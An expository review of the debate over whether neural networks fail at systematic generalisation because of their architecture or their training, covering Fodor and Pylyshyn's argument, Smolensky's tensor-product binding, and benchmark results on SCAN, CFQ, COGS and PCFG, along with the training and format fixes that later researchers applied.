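# Do neural networks fail at systematic generalisation because of their architecture or because of how they are trained?

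## What is systematic generalisation, and what would count as a fault of the architecture?

Systematic generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly. A learner who knows what "jump", "jump twice" and "skip" mean should be able to carry out "skip twice" at the first attempt. People do this with little effort. Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind current language models, often fail at it when trained in the usual way. Researchers have argued about the reason since the 1980s. Some think the networks' design rules the ability out, or at least works against it. Others think the design is good enough but the usual training never rewards the ability.

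Systematic generalisation is related to two older terms, systematicity and productivity. Systematicity comes from the philosophy of mind, where it means that a mind able to think one thought can also think its structural variants. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Machine-learning papers often use the word more loosely to mean success on new combinations. Productivity is the ability to handle expressions longer or more deeply nested than any in the training data.

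In 1994 the computer scientist Robert Hadley proposed a scale for how new a combination is relative to the training data. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) applies it to modern tests. A learner has weak systematicity if it can handle new sentences in which every word is in a position it has occupied before, for example "Mary loves John" after "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim". Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with embedded clauses. Strong systematicity means handling a word in a position it never occupied in training, as when a learner that has met "skip" only on its own must interpret "skip twice". Vegner and colleagues conjecture that weak systematicity gives no productivity, because a sentence longer than any in training must put at least one word in a position new to that word.

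### Networks and how they learn

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the total. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers. The architecture is the part that stays fixed during training, which includes the layers, the connections and any special-purpose modules. The training protocol is everything else that shapes the learned weights, including the data, the mix of tasks, the objective, the optimiser settings and the rule for when to stop.

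Most of the experiments use sequence-to-sequence networks, which turn one string of symbols into another. For example, a network given the command "jump twice" should output the actions JUMP JUMP. An encoder converts the input into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder produces the output one symbol at a time. Researchers usually report exact-match accuracy, the share of test items whose whole output is correct, so one wrong action in a string of twenty makes the item count as wrong.

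The older encoders and decoders were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps one running summary of what it has read, called its hidden state. The LSTM (long short-term memory) adds a separate memory and learned gates that control how much to keep, overwrite and pass on at each step, which helps it retain information from early in the string.

The transformer, which dates from 2017, drops the running summary and lets each position in the string draw directly on any other through attention. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, explain the mechanism for readers outside the field. At each position the network computes a query (roughly, what information would be useful here), a key (what information this position has) and a value (the content to pass on). With these stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and with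 d the length of a key vector,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

The product QKᵀ scores every query against every key. The softmax function turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one, and each position receives the weighted average of the values. For "skip twice", the query at "twice" might match the key of the word before it and fetch "skip", which later layers could then double. Nothing in the design requires this, because the designer does not specify what goes into the queries and keys. Russin and colleagues note that a transformer has no built-in sensitivity to how phrases divide into parts.

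A network that gives the right output for "jump twice" may have learned a rule (do the preceding action two times) or stored the whole phrase, since both fit the training data. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit equally well. In an example from *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), a learner is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asked for another valid string. Two learners can answer differently, even though the evidence favours neither answer. One offers "3,4 -> 5" because it takes the string to be about the number line. Another offers "3,4 -> 3" because it assumes that valid strings should share characters with the original.

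Conventional training does little to distinguish the rule from the stored phrase. It fits one fixed dataset for one task, and the researcher picks the settings by checking performance on in-distribution examples, which come from the same source and have the same statistics as the training data. The two solutions can score alike on those examples but differ on out-of-distribution ones such as "skip twice".

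### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The best-known case against the architecture comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, whose 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* argues against connectionism, the project of modelling the mind with neural networks. They point out that someone who learned a language from an enormous phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker is in that position. They say the same is true of thought, and that nobody has a mind that consists of the ability to think seventy-four unrelated thoughts. They call such a mind punctate, and they want a theory of mind that explains why there are none.

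An older argument, from productivity, needed to assume that human capacities are unbounded in principle. Connectionists denied this, pointing to sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which most readers fail to understand. The argument from systematicity needs only the observation that the abilities come in clusters.

A symbolic system represents "a stands in relation R to b", or aRb, with three separate parts, a, R and b, and a rule such as "if t and u are terms, then tRu is well formed". A system that can represent aRb this way therefore has everything it needs to represent bRa. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, show that one can prevent this by splitting the terms into two classes and letting only members of the first stand on the left. But that takes a longer rule and a special reason for adopting it, which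 is why they say that symbolic systems are systematic "by default".

A network has no such default. If one node stands for the whole thought aRb, a network can have that node without having another for bRa. Breaking the thought into features does not help if the features are of the wrong kind. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a network with one feature for John-as-agent and another for John-as-patient, and observe that within the network these are no more closely related than either is to the feature "has a handle".

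Fodor and Pylyshyn did expect gaps in what networks can do. But they accepted that a network can implement a symbol system, and that one could make it a policy to build only networks in which every aRb node comes with a bRa node. They objected that such a policy does not explain why minds are systematic. In their view, a theory of mind has to supply a mechanism that makes systematic minds the only kind that occur, and the only such mechanism they knew of was structured symbols. Many later papers have nonetheless read their argument as a prediction that networks cannot behave systematically.

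Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this with a language of exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four is probably the most efficient way to store it, and a mind that used the list would make no errors. But if every speaker had all four sentences, never three and never five, the list would not explain why, whereas an analysis into a, b and R would.

Russin and colleagues recount a test that the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in the 1980s. His toy language has ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred sentences, which a speaker might know through twenty word meanings or through a hundred separate facts. To find out which, the tester teaches the speaker one sentence with a new name in it, Fz, and checks whether the speaker then understands Gz and Hz without being taught them. The "skip twice" test works in roughly the same way. Such behavioural evidence about internal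 structure can mislead in either direction. A system can pass by some trick that the test failed to exclude. Vegner and colleagues point out that a system can also fail even though one of its components represents the parts properly, if a less systematic component stands between that one and the output.

### Replies to the argument

Some critics denied that symbolic systems do any better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the point: a programmer can write rules that make a symbolic machine recognise "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". If systematicity must follow from the architecture as a matter of natural law, neither symbolic systems nor networks qualify. The philosopher David Chalmers added that the argument against networks proves too much. It relies on basic features that networks keep even when they implement a symbol system, so it would imply that those networks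 are unsystematic too. Since the brain is a network of neurons, it would also imply that human thought is unsystematic. These replies seriously weaken the claim that only symbolic architectures guarantee systematicity. They don't refute the weaker claim that networks need something extra to be systematic, whereas symbolic systems need extra rules to be unsystematic.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky set out to supply the something extra. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, treats a structure as a set of roles with a filler in each. In the string "aba" the roles are first, second and third position, and the fillers are a, b and a. Each filler and each role gets its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector (the tensor product, written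 ⊗), and to represent the whole string one adds the bindings up:

aba = a⊗r₁ + b⊗r₂ + a⊗r₃.

For example, a could be (1, 0), b could be (0, 1), and the roles for first, second and third position could be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each binding is a grid of two rows and three columns, and the bindings for "aba" sum to a grid with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The string "bab" gives the same rows in the opposite order. Multiplying the grid for "aba" by the vector for second position returns (0, 1), which is b. The vectors can also be arbitrary patterns spread over all the units, and the fillers can still be recovered exactly, provided that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

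For sentences, the roles could be agent and patient. The vector for John is then the same whether John loves or is loved, so a network that can form one sentence has what it needs to form the other. Philosophers went on disputing whether John is literally part of the summed pattern, as the word is part of the written sentence. It matters more for the dispute over architecture and training that Smolensky worked out the scheme by hand. He considered the objection that a network with the right learning rule would find such representations unaided. He answered that the learning rules of the day did not seem powerful enough, and that someone would still have to explain how the learned representations worked. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, he accepted that it takes considerable ingenuity to obtain in a network what symbolic systems have automatically.

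Other critics questioned whether people are as systematic as the argument assumes. Griffiths and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on heuristics in rule-learning tasks and let their knowledge of the world interfere with judgments of logical validity, and they think networks that show the same lapses may describe the mind better than pure symbol systems do. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already given part of an answer. People often perform better with more time, more motivation or a pencil and paper, which suggests that the underlying ability is intact and that limits on memory and attention get in its way. *Systematicity redux* (2009), a later defence of the challenge, maintains that thought is systematic once the notion is defined carefully. The critics' point lowers the standard for a network meant to match human behaviour, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants a network to handle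 "skip twice" correctly every time. It also does not explain why human abilities cluster as much as they do.

### Four claims

Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, restated the charge as one about networks "as they are commonly constructed and trained". The phrase puts the design and the training side by side, and much of the later argument has consisted of attempts to get them apart. When someone blames the architecture for a failure of systematic generalisation, the claim may be any of these:

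1. No setting of the weights would make the network generalise correctly.
2. Suitable weights exist, but ordinary training does not find them.
3. Training finds them only if the data have particular properties.
4. Training finds them, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Only the claim that no suitable weights exist places the fault entirely in the architecture. It is false of networks in general, because one can build a network that mimics a computer's circuits, as Fodor and Pylyshyn acknowledged. It can still be true of a specific design on a specific task, such as a transformer with a fixed number of layers on inputs of unlimited length. Establishing it requires a proof, but a single working network, even one with hand-set weights, is enough to refute it.

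If an architecture has weights that would solve the task but ordinary training doesn't find them, the failure comes from the combination of architecture and training, and changing either could fix it. Such a result doesn't show that transformers cannot do the task, or that the architecture played no part in the failure, since a different architecture might have succeeded with the same training.

Claims about data depend on coverage, meaning which parts and combinations of parts appear in the training set. A learner that has seen "twice" after only one verb has little reason to infer a general rule rather than memorise the phrase. Some dependence on coverage is not a fault, because a learner with no evidence about "twice" could not get it right. The architecture may be at fault when a network needs far more coverage than a person or another network does.

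Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves made the claim about guarantees, and no accuracy score can refute it by itself. People who think their challenge still stands disagree about what would meet it. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that one network that generalises systematically would not contradict the 1988 argument, but a learning method that reliably produced such networks would. Researchers can measure a method's reliability by training many times from different random starting weights and on many tasks. Goodale and Mascarenhas also want an explanation of why the method produces systematic networks, and would not accept perfect scores as a substitute.

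The word "architecture" is also ambiguous. Fodor and Pylyshyn used it to mean the basic operations and resources that a mind applies to its representations, the sort of thing a user's manual would list. By that definition, a network that learned through training to run a symbol system would have a symbolic architecture, even if its layers were unchanged. An engineer would say that the architecture had stayed the same and that training had produced the new ability. The two could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether architecture or training was responsible.

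### Two controlled comparisons

One way to test whether the architecture is at fault is to keep it fixed and change the training. Suppose a standard transformer fails on "skip twice" after conventional training, but succeeds when it is trained again from scratch with different data or a different stopping rule. Then suitable weights exist and training can reach them, so the first failure did not show that the architecture was incapable. The best-known experiment of this kind is meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), in which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard transformer on a stream of small invented languages. They would have learned much less from continued failure, because there is always another training method to try. This is why proofs matter so much to the argument that the architecture is at fault.

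The other comparison keeps the data and objective fixed and changes the architecture, for example by replacing an LSTM with a transformer or adding a module that binds words to roles. If one design generalises and the other does not, they differ in inductive bias, but the one that fails may still have the capacity to generalise. Holding every training setting fixed can be unfair, because a learning rate that suits an LSTM may keep a transformer from learning well. A fair comparison tunes each design separately by the same procedure, which makes the choice of tuning examples part of the experiment.

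Either comparison can mislead if the change supplies the solution to the test. New training data may contain the test combinations, or near copies of them, so that the network can succeed without generalising. A new architecture may have the benchmark's rules built into it. Smolensky warned of this danger in his own field, where an excessively generous representation may essentially solve the problem beforehand. One useful check is to work out which of Hadley's levels the test still requires, given the new data. Another is to try the successful architecture on a task that its designer did not have in mind.

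Both comparisons can also succeed on the same task. In that case, the original failure came from the combination of architecture and training, and a designer can fix it by changing either one.

### Cases that blur the line

Some changes are hard to classify as either architecture or training. Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformer designers add position encoding, extra numbers that mark where each symbol is. Position encoding is part of the architecture, but in some versions the network learns a separate vector for each position, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the longest training example. If such a network fails on longer inputs, the design and the length of the training examples together caused the failure.

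Weight sharing, the use of the same weights in several places, is similar. A recurrent network applies one set of weights at every step, while an ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer. Forcing all the layers to share weights changes the architecture, and lets the network repeat in each layer what it learns to do in another. A training penalty that pulls the layers' weights towards each other would have nearly the same effect, but it would be part of the training protocol.

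Earlier training also makes it harder to separate architecture from training. A large language model can often work out a new task from a few examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. Its weights don't change in the process, so for that task they are as fixed as its layers. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that a pretrained network can have quite different inductive biases from the same network trained from scratch, and report that some researchers would treat the two as different kinds of learner.

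A model can also write out intermediate steps, often called chain of thought, and read them back before it answers. The layers and weights stay the same, but each symbol the model writes gives it another pass through the network and a place to keep a result. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that networks cannot have expandable memory. They argued that a computer in the style of Alan Turing's gets more memory from a longer tape and remains the same machine, whereas a network gets more memory only from more units, which make it a different network. Text that the model writes for itself works rather like the tape, up to the maximum length of the input. A transformer that must answer at once may therefore have different limits from the same transformer with room to write, even though the architecture is the same and, if the model already knows how to write out its steps, so is the training.

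## How much of the early failure came from training settings?

Between 2018 and 2020, four sets of test problems revived the old argument about systematic generalisation in machine learning. On each, networks with conventional training did well on ordinary test items and much worse on new combinations of the same parts. Some researchers concluded that standard networks lacked the capacity to generalise systematically. Others then left the networks almost unchanged and adjusted ordinary settings, such as how long training lasts. That closed most of the gap on some tests and none on others.

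### The four benchmarks

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" should produce LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, where LTURN is a left turn. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks in 180 configurations, five times each. When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best configuration got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy.

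They then tested harder splits. In the length split, training covered every command that needs at most 22 actions, and the test covered those that need 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. In the "add jump" split, training included "jump" only as a command by itself, along with all the composed commands for the other verbs. The test used commands such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice", and the best network got 1.2% right. On Hadley's scale, the "add jump" split requires strong systematicity.

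The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3% accuracy. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left and jump left", so the network was trained on it inside longer sequences, whereas JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump". The network's hidden states fit this explanation, since they did not group "jump" with similar verbs. The state for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk" (cosine similarities of 0.73 and 0.65, where 1 means the same direction), but the training command nearest to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15.

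CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions) comes from Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. It pairs 239,357 English questions with queries to a database. "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands for a name, should become "select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}". Instead of withholding one word or one range of lengths, Keysers and colleagues measured how much the training and test data differ as a whole. They distinguished atoms, the single rules that generate a question, from compounds, the combinations of those rules. If item k has frequency pₖ in the training data and qₖ in the test data, the divergence is

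1 − Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α),

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they share nothing. They set α to 0.5 for atoms and to 0.1 for compounds. The low value makes it matter mostly whether a compound occurs in training at all: a frequency of 0.001 raised to the power 0.1 is still about 0.5, but a frequency of zero stays zero. A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split keeps the atom divergence at or below 0.02 and pushes the compound divergence as high as it will go, which was about 0.7.

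On random splits of CFQ, an LSTM with attention, a transformer and a universal transformer (one that uses the same weights in every layer) all scored above 97%. On the maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits, they scored 14.9%, 17.9% and 18.9%. Compound divergence predicted accuracy well (R² of 0.81 to 0.88), but the difference in length between training and test items predicted it poorly (R² of 0.11 to 0.22), so these failures weren't mainly due to length.

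In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) trained networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1), meaning that there is a cat and it is the agent of a smiling event. The numbers are word positions, counted from zero. The test has 21 kinds of new combination, with 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it has not occurred before. For example, "hedgehog" is only a subject in training and is an object in the test. The other three are structural. In one, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training and then as subjects in the test. The other two nest clauses or prepositional phrases to depths of 3 to 12, compared with 0 to 2 in training.

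Kim and Linzen's networks scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences. On the new combinations, the transformer averaged 35%, an LSTM that reads in one direction averaged 32%, and one that reads in both directions averaged 16%. All three scored at or near zero on the structural kinds of new combination. A transformer with five times as many weights did no better. Kim and Linzen concluded that higher accuracy would take a stronger bias towards structure than these designs have.

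PCFG SET (usually just PCFG, after the type of grammar that generates it) consists of instructions for editing strings. For example, "echo remove_first D K , E F" drops the first string and repeats the last letter of the second, which gives E F F. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) used it to test several abilities in *Compositionality decomposed*. To test systematicity, they withheld four pairs of functions from training, such as "swap" directly followed by "repeat", and tested on sequences that contain them. To test productivity, they trained on sequences with up to eight functions and tested on longer ones. Their transformer scored 92% on ordinary test items, 72% on systematicity and 50% on productivity. Their LSTM scored 79%, 53% and 30%. They took their settings from earlier work on comparable data without searching for better ones, and warned readers not to treat the results as general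 claims about LSTMs, convolutional networks or transformers.

### When to stop training

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) addressed that doubt in *The Devil is in the Detail*. They pointed out that most of the transformer baselines used settings taken from machine translation, and re-examined those settings on all four benchmarks.

Of the training settings, early stopping mattered most. It ends training when performance on held-out validation data stops improving. Kim and Linzen measured the loss on ordinary validation sentences every 500 steps and stopped after five checks without improvement. (The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability.) When Csordás and colleagues switched off only early stopping in Kim and Linzen's code, accuracy on the new combinations rose from 35% to 65%. In their own implementation,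 they trained for a fixed 50,000 steps, kept the learning rate constant, dropped label smoothing (a technique that discourages full confidence in any answer) and scaled the word vectors differently. The standard transformer then reached 80%, and their best variant 81%.

Early stopping hurt accuracy on new combinations because the validation sentences came from the same source as the training sentences. The networks soon got nearly all the validation sentences right, so validation accuracy could no longer show improvement. Accuracy on the new combinations kept rising long afterwards, and in some runs early stopping would have kept a model with less than half the accuracy that further training reached. The original procedure was also sensitive to the random seed, and changing it from 1 to 2 in the official code reduced accuracy to 2.5%.

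The same problem affects every other choice a researcher makes using ordinary validation data. Csordás and colleagues compared three ways of scaling the word and position vectors on COGS. All three reached 100% accuracy on validation sentences, but their accuracies on new combinations were 62%, 78% and 80%. On a version of the SCAN length split, four transformer designs all reached 100% on validation data, but their test accuracies ranged from 21% to 100%, so choosing among them by validation accuracy would have meant picking at random.

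Validation loss is also an unreliable guide, even when the validation data contain new combinations. On COGS and one of the CFQ splits, loss and accuracy on the new combinations rose together during training. This can happen because the average loss depends heavily on the items that the network gets badly wrong. If the probability of one right answer rises from 0.4 to 0.9 while that of another falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first item's loss drops by about 0.8 and the second's grows by 4.6. The average loss gets worse although the network now answers one more item correctly. Csordás and colleagues found this pattern when they separated the CFQ items that the network solved at some point in training from those it never solved.

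They found all this by looking at accuracy on the test items, which researchers normally avoid because it lets information about the test leak into the choice of model. They also reported only the best scaling they had tried for each test. The leak probably accounts for little of the gain on COGS, since two of the three scalings ended within two points of each other and training for 50,000 steps is too crude a rule to be closely fitted to the test. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) also reproduced the result in *ReCOGS*, where they trained a smaller transformer for a fixed 300 passes through the data in each of 20 runs and got 81.3% on average.

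Wu and colleagues trained an LSTM for a fixed 200 passes over the training data, and its accuracy stayed at 32.1%. In Kim and Linzen's experiment, the transformer and the one-directional LSTM had looked about equally bad. Without early stopping, they were almost 50 points apart. So early stopping had made the transformer look incapable and hidden a difference between the two architectures.

Keysers and colleagues had recommended tuning only on random splits. They argued that this measures how a model copes with a test that nobody foresaw, while tuning on data that resemble the test measures whether an architecture can be made to generalise in one particular way. Csordás and colleagues instead wanted a validation set made of new combinations, with a separate, harder test set. An engineer who can't predict what users will ask has reason to follow Keysers and colleagues. But a researcher who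 wants to know whether the architecture is to blame first has to find good settings for it, which takes validation data on which good and bad settings give different results.

### When to end the output

Besides having their training ended too soon by early stopping, networks tend to end their outputs too soon. At each step, a decoder chooses between another action and a special end-of-sequence symbol. If no training answer has more than 22 actions, the symbol never appears after the 23rd position, and a network can learn to end every answer by then. This fits the training data perfectly but fails on every longer answer.

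Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, separated a network's ability to produce the right output from its ability to stop at the right point. They trained some networks with a symbol marking the end of each output and others without it. They then tested both kinds by preventing them from stopping and cutting each output at the correct length. On SCAN's original length split, an LSTM trained with the symbol scored 16% when it stopped on its own and 18% when its output was cut at the correct length. An LSTM trained without the symbol scored 61% with the same cut. The corresponding figures for a transformer were 0%, 53% and 58%.

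The transformer could mostly produce the right content but stopped too early. For the LSTM, learning to predict the end had also made the content worse. Newman and colleagues plotted the LSTM's hidden states and found that once the end symbol became the most probable output, the state stayed in one region. When forced to continue, the network tended to repeat its last action or add irrelevant ones.

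Leaving the end symbol out of the training data isn't a usable repair, because the resulting network never stops. The effect also varies by task. Newman and colleagues found no consistent benefit in German-to-English translation. In Kim and Linzen's experiment, 90.3% of the errors on deeper nesting were outputs that ended too early, although an output that ends early can also be wrong in other ways. On PCFG, Hupkes and colleagues found that the wrong answer was simply a piece of the right one in 8% of the transformer's errors and 22% of the LSTM's, so they ruled out premature endings as the main cause.

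Csordás and colleagues tried to remove the problem by changing the architecture. Their baseline transformer, like Newman and colleagues', used absolute position encoding, in which the added numbers depend on a symbol's place in the string. Here a fixed formula supplies them, even for places beyond the longest training example, but the network can still tie the end symbol to particular places. Relative position encoding gives it only the distance between two symbols. Attention from position i to position j then gets the score

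qᵢ·kⱼ + qᵢ·rᵢ₋ⱼ + u·kⱼ + v·rᵢ₋ⱼ,

where qᵢ is the query at i, kⱼ is the key at j, rᵢ₋ⱼ is a vector for the distance between them, and u and v are learned vectors that are the same everywhere. The first term is ordinary attention. The second lets a query look for something at a certain distance, for example "the action before this one". The last two express general preferences for some contents and some distances. Nothing in the formula depends on whether i is 5 or 50, except through the difference.

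They tested this on SCAN with several cutoffs for the longest training answer. The original cutoff of 22 actions excludes a combination of words as well as long answers. A command such as "walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions, so the training set has no example of "around" with "thrice", a pattern found in about 80% of the test items. Newman and colleagues had therefore made further splits with cutoffs from 24 to 40.

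Csordás and colleagues call absolute position encoding the main cause of the end-of-sequence problem in transformers, and their evidence is good at cutoffs from 26 upwards. At a cutoff of 26, a universal transformer that predicted its own endings scored 21% with absolute encoding and 100% with relative encoding. An ordinary transformer went from 30% to 72% on average, with large differences between runs. Longer training examples didn't help absolute encoding, which scored zero at cutoffs of 33, 36 and 40. At a cutoff of 22, relative encoding reached only 20%, about what a network would score if it got everything right except the items with the missing pattern. Absolute encoding also can't be the only cause in neural networks generally, since LSTMs have the same problem and use no position encoding.

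### Which fixes were training and which were architecture

Most of the changes are clearly either training or architectural. Training length, learning rate, label smoothing and early stopping are part of the training protocol, while relative position encoding and sharing weights across all layers are part of the architecture.

The scaling of word and position vectors is harder to classify as architecture or training. The original transformer multiplies each word vector by √d, where d is the vector's dimension, and adds the position vector. Csordás and colleagues preferred to leave the word vector alone and divide the position vector by √d. Given the same word vectors, the two sums differ only by an overall factor of √d, so both schemes can express the same mixtures of word and position. They differ in the size of the vectors at the start of training, which affects how easily the network learns.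 It therefore makes sense to count the scaling as a training setting, even though it is part of the code that defines the network.

The following table gives the accuracies that Csordás and colleagues report, in per cent, next to the earlier transformer baselines.

| Transformer | Changed part | COGS | PCFG productivity | PCFG systematicity | SCAN length, cutoff 26 | CFQ, MCD splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
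| First baseline | none | 35 | 50 | 72 | 0 | 18 |
| Standard design, new settings | training | 80 | 65 | 87 | 30 | 20 |
| Plus relative positions | architecture | 81 | unstable | 89 | 72 | 20 |
| Plus shared weights | architecture | 78 | 78 | 93 | 21 | 20 |
| Plus both | architecture | 77 | 85 | 96 | 100 | 20 |

On COGS, training settings account for the whole gain, and the architectural changes made almost no difference. On PCFG productivity, 15 of the 35 points came from training and 20 from architecture. On SCAN, most of the gain came from architecture, and training alone doesn't explain the first 30 points, because Csordás and colleagues also gave the encoder and the decoder a third layer. These shares depend on the order in which one adds the changes. Nobody in this comparison ran the improved architectures with the old, short training, where they might have helped more or less.

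Csordás and colleagues credit the first improvement on PCFG to longer training, about 237 passes through the data instead of 25. But their detailed results show that long training with the original baseline's vector scaling gave 47% on productivity, with a standard deviation of 27 points, and 75% on systematicity. They reached 65% and 87% only with a different scaling. Longer training therefore doesn't explain the whole improvement, though by the reasoning above both changes are training settings.

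Shared weights plausibly help because an ordinary transformer tends to learn each operation in a series at a different layer. If "swap" never came before "repeat" in training, the later layer that needs to do "repeat" may never have learned it. Sharing the weights makes an operation learned at one layer available at every layer. The gain did not come from extra capacity, because on PCFG the universal transformer, which shares its weights across layers, had 7.9 million weights and the ordinary one had 44.7 million.

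### What the new settings left unsolved

Accuracy on CFQ hardly changed. All four designs averaged 20% on the MCD splits, with about 40% on the first split and about 10% on the other two. This is weaker evidence against the training explanation than it looks, because Keysers and colleagues had already used a fixed number of training steps, so there was no early stopping to remove, and Csordás and colleagues mostly reused their settings. Csordás and colleagues tested new architectures on CFQ much more than new training settings, and they did not report results on SCAN's "add jump" split. Networks with symbolic components solve SCAN completely, though Csordás and colleagues note that methods inspired by SCAN have brought only limited gains elsewhere.

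Wu and colleagues' breakdown shows that the model with 81% on COGS scored 95% on the lexical kinds of generalisation and 0% on each of the three structural kinds. Because 18 of the 21 kinds are lexical, a network that failed every structural item could still score almost 86%. The whole improvement from 35% to 81% came from putting familiar words into familiar structures more accurately. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes this part of COGS as learning to fill fixed templates. By that account, better training had fixed the easier problem, and Kim and Linzen's conclusion that standard networks lack a bias towards structure still held for the harder one.

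### Errors that came from the format of the answers

Wu and colleagues doubted even that. COGS is meant to test whether a network can work out the meaning of a sentence, but it checks whether the network writes one particular formula, symbol for symbol. Many formulas express the same meaning, so they tested whether the choice of formula affected the scores.

They first removed redundant symbols. COGS writes a variable as an x, an underscore and a number. Deleting the x and the underscore throughout raised the transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on sentences in which a name seen only in isolation during training becomes an object. They attribute the difference to the very lopsided distribution of symbols in the original format. In the training formulas, a comma precedes "x" 44,846 times and "Emma", the most common name, 4,279 times, so a decoder that has just written a comma is much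 more likely to write "x", even where a name belongs. The deletion did not significantly improve accuracy on the structural kinds of generalisation.

In COGS, a benchmark where networks translate sentences into logical formulas, each variable's number is the position of a word in the sentence. Deeper nesting makes sentences longer, so it requires higher numbers. If the highest number in training is 47, the network's vector for 48 keeps its random starting value. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the variables, which gave the networks long inputs and high numbers without any deeper nesting. With up to 3,072 of these added examples, both the LSTM and the transformer scored far above the best published results on deeper nesting. Kim and Linzen had considered a similar explanation but rejected it as insufficient, because only 0.5% of the errors on deeper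 nesting had the right structure with wrong numbers. The two findings are compatible because the joined examples also taught the networks to produce long outputs, so the improvement need not have come from the higher numbers alone.

The hardest test sentences had a phrase like "the cake on the plate" as their subject, and the listed models all scored zero on them. In training, such phrases occur only as objects, late in the sentence. Because variables are numbered by word position, the network sees these phrases only with high numbers. Wu and colleagues moved the object to the front in 5% of the relevant training sentences ("The box in the tent Emma lent") and added meaningless "um"s to shift the numbering. The transformer's score rose from 0% to 20.5%, and the LSTM's rose to 8.7%.

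They also added training sentences with another sort of modifier, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". When the formulas for these sentences used the same symbol as those for prepositional phrases, the transformer reached 82.7% and the LSTM 88.7%. This gain is much larger, but it is weaker evidence about the format because the new sentences have modified nouns as subjects. The structure is then no longer new to the network, and the test becomes closer to a lexical one. The 20.5% is the better estimate of how much the numbering alone had lowered the transformer's accuracy.

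Wu and colleagues add that the score of zero may have been unfair. Languages often treat subjects and objects differently. A learner that has seen modifiers only on objects could reasonably infer that subjects can't have them, so the training data don't determine which answer is right.

A format can also make a test too easy. Some researchers had raised scores on COGS by translating its formulas into a version without variables. In that version, "A zebra needs to walk" becomes need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra)), which means that a zebra needs some zebra, possibly a different one, to walk. Models therefore no longer had to keep track of which individual is which.

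Wu and colleagues made these changes in a revised benchmark, ReCOGS, which removes the redundant symbols, includes the joined examples and fronted objects, and gives variables random numbers. An answer counts as correct if it matches the right formula after variables are consistently renamed and clauses reordered. Both networks still scored almost 100% on ordinary test items. On modified subjects, the transformer now averaged 4.5% and the LSTM 13.4%. Both did significantly better when Wu and colleagues restored the numbering by word position. The old numbering had kept the networks from succeeding on some sentences, but it had also made it much easier to track who did what, because the networks could get the variable from the word order.

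## Does a wider range of training examples remove the failures?

Several failures remained after researchers improved the training settings and used cleaner answer formats, including those on the CFQ splits and on COGS sentences with new structures. Another possible cause is poor coverage in the training data, which researchers test by changing the examples while keeping the network the same. In most of these experiments, a wider range of combinations helped a great deal, while more examples of the same combinations helped little.

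### More words in SCAN

In SCAN's "add jump" split, the training data include "jump" only as a command by itself. Lake and Baroni tried adding some longer commands that contain it. According to *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019), their best LSTM still scored below 39% with eight such commands in the training set and improved with more. But adding these commands also makes the test easier, because "jump" in a longer command is no longer new to the model.

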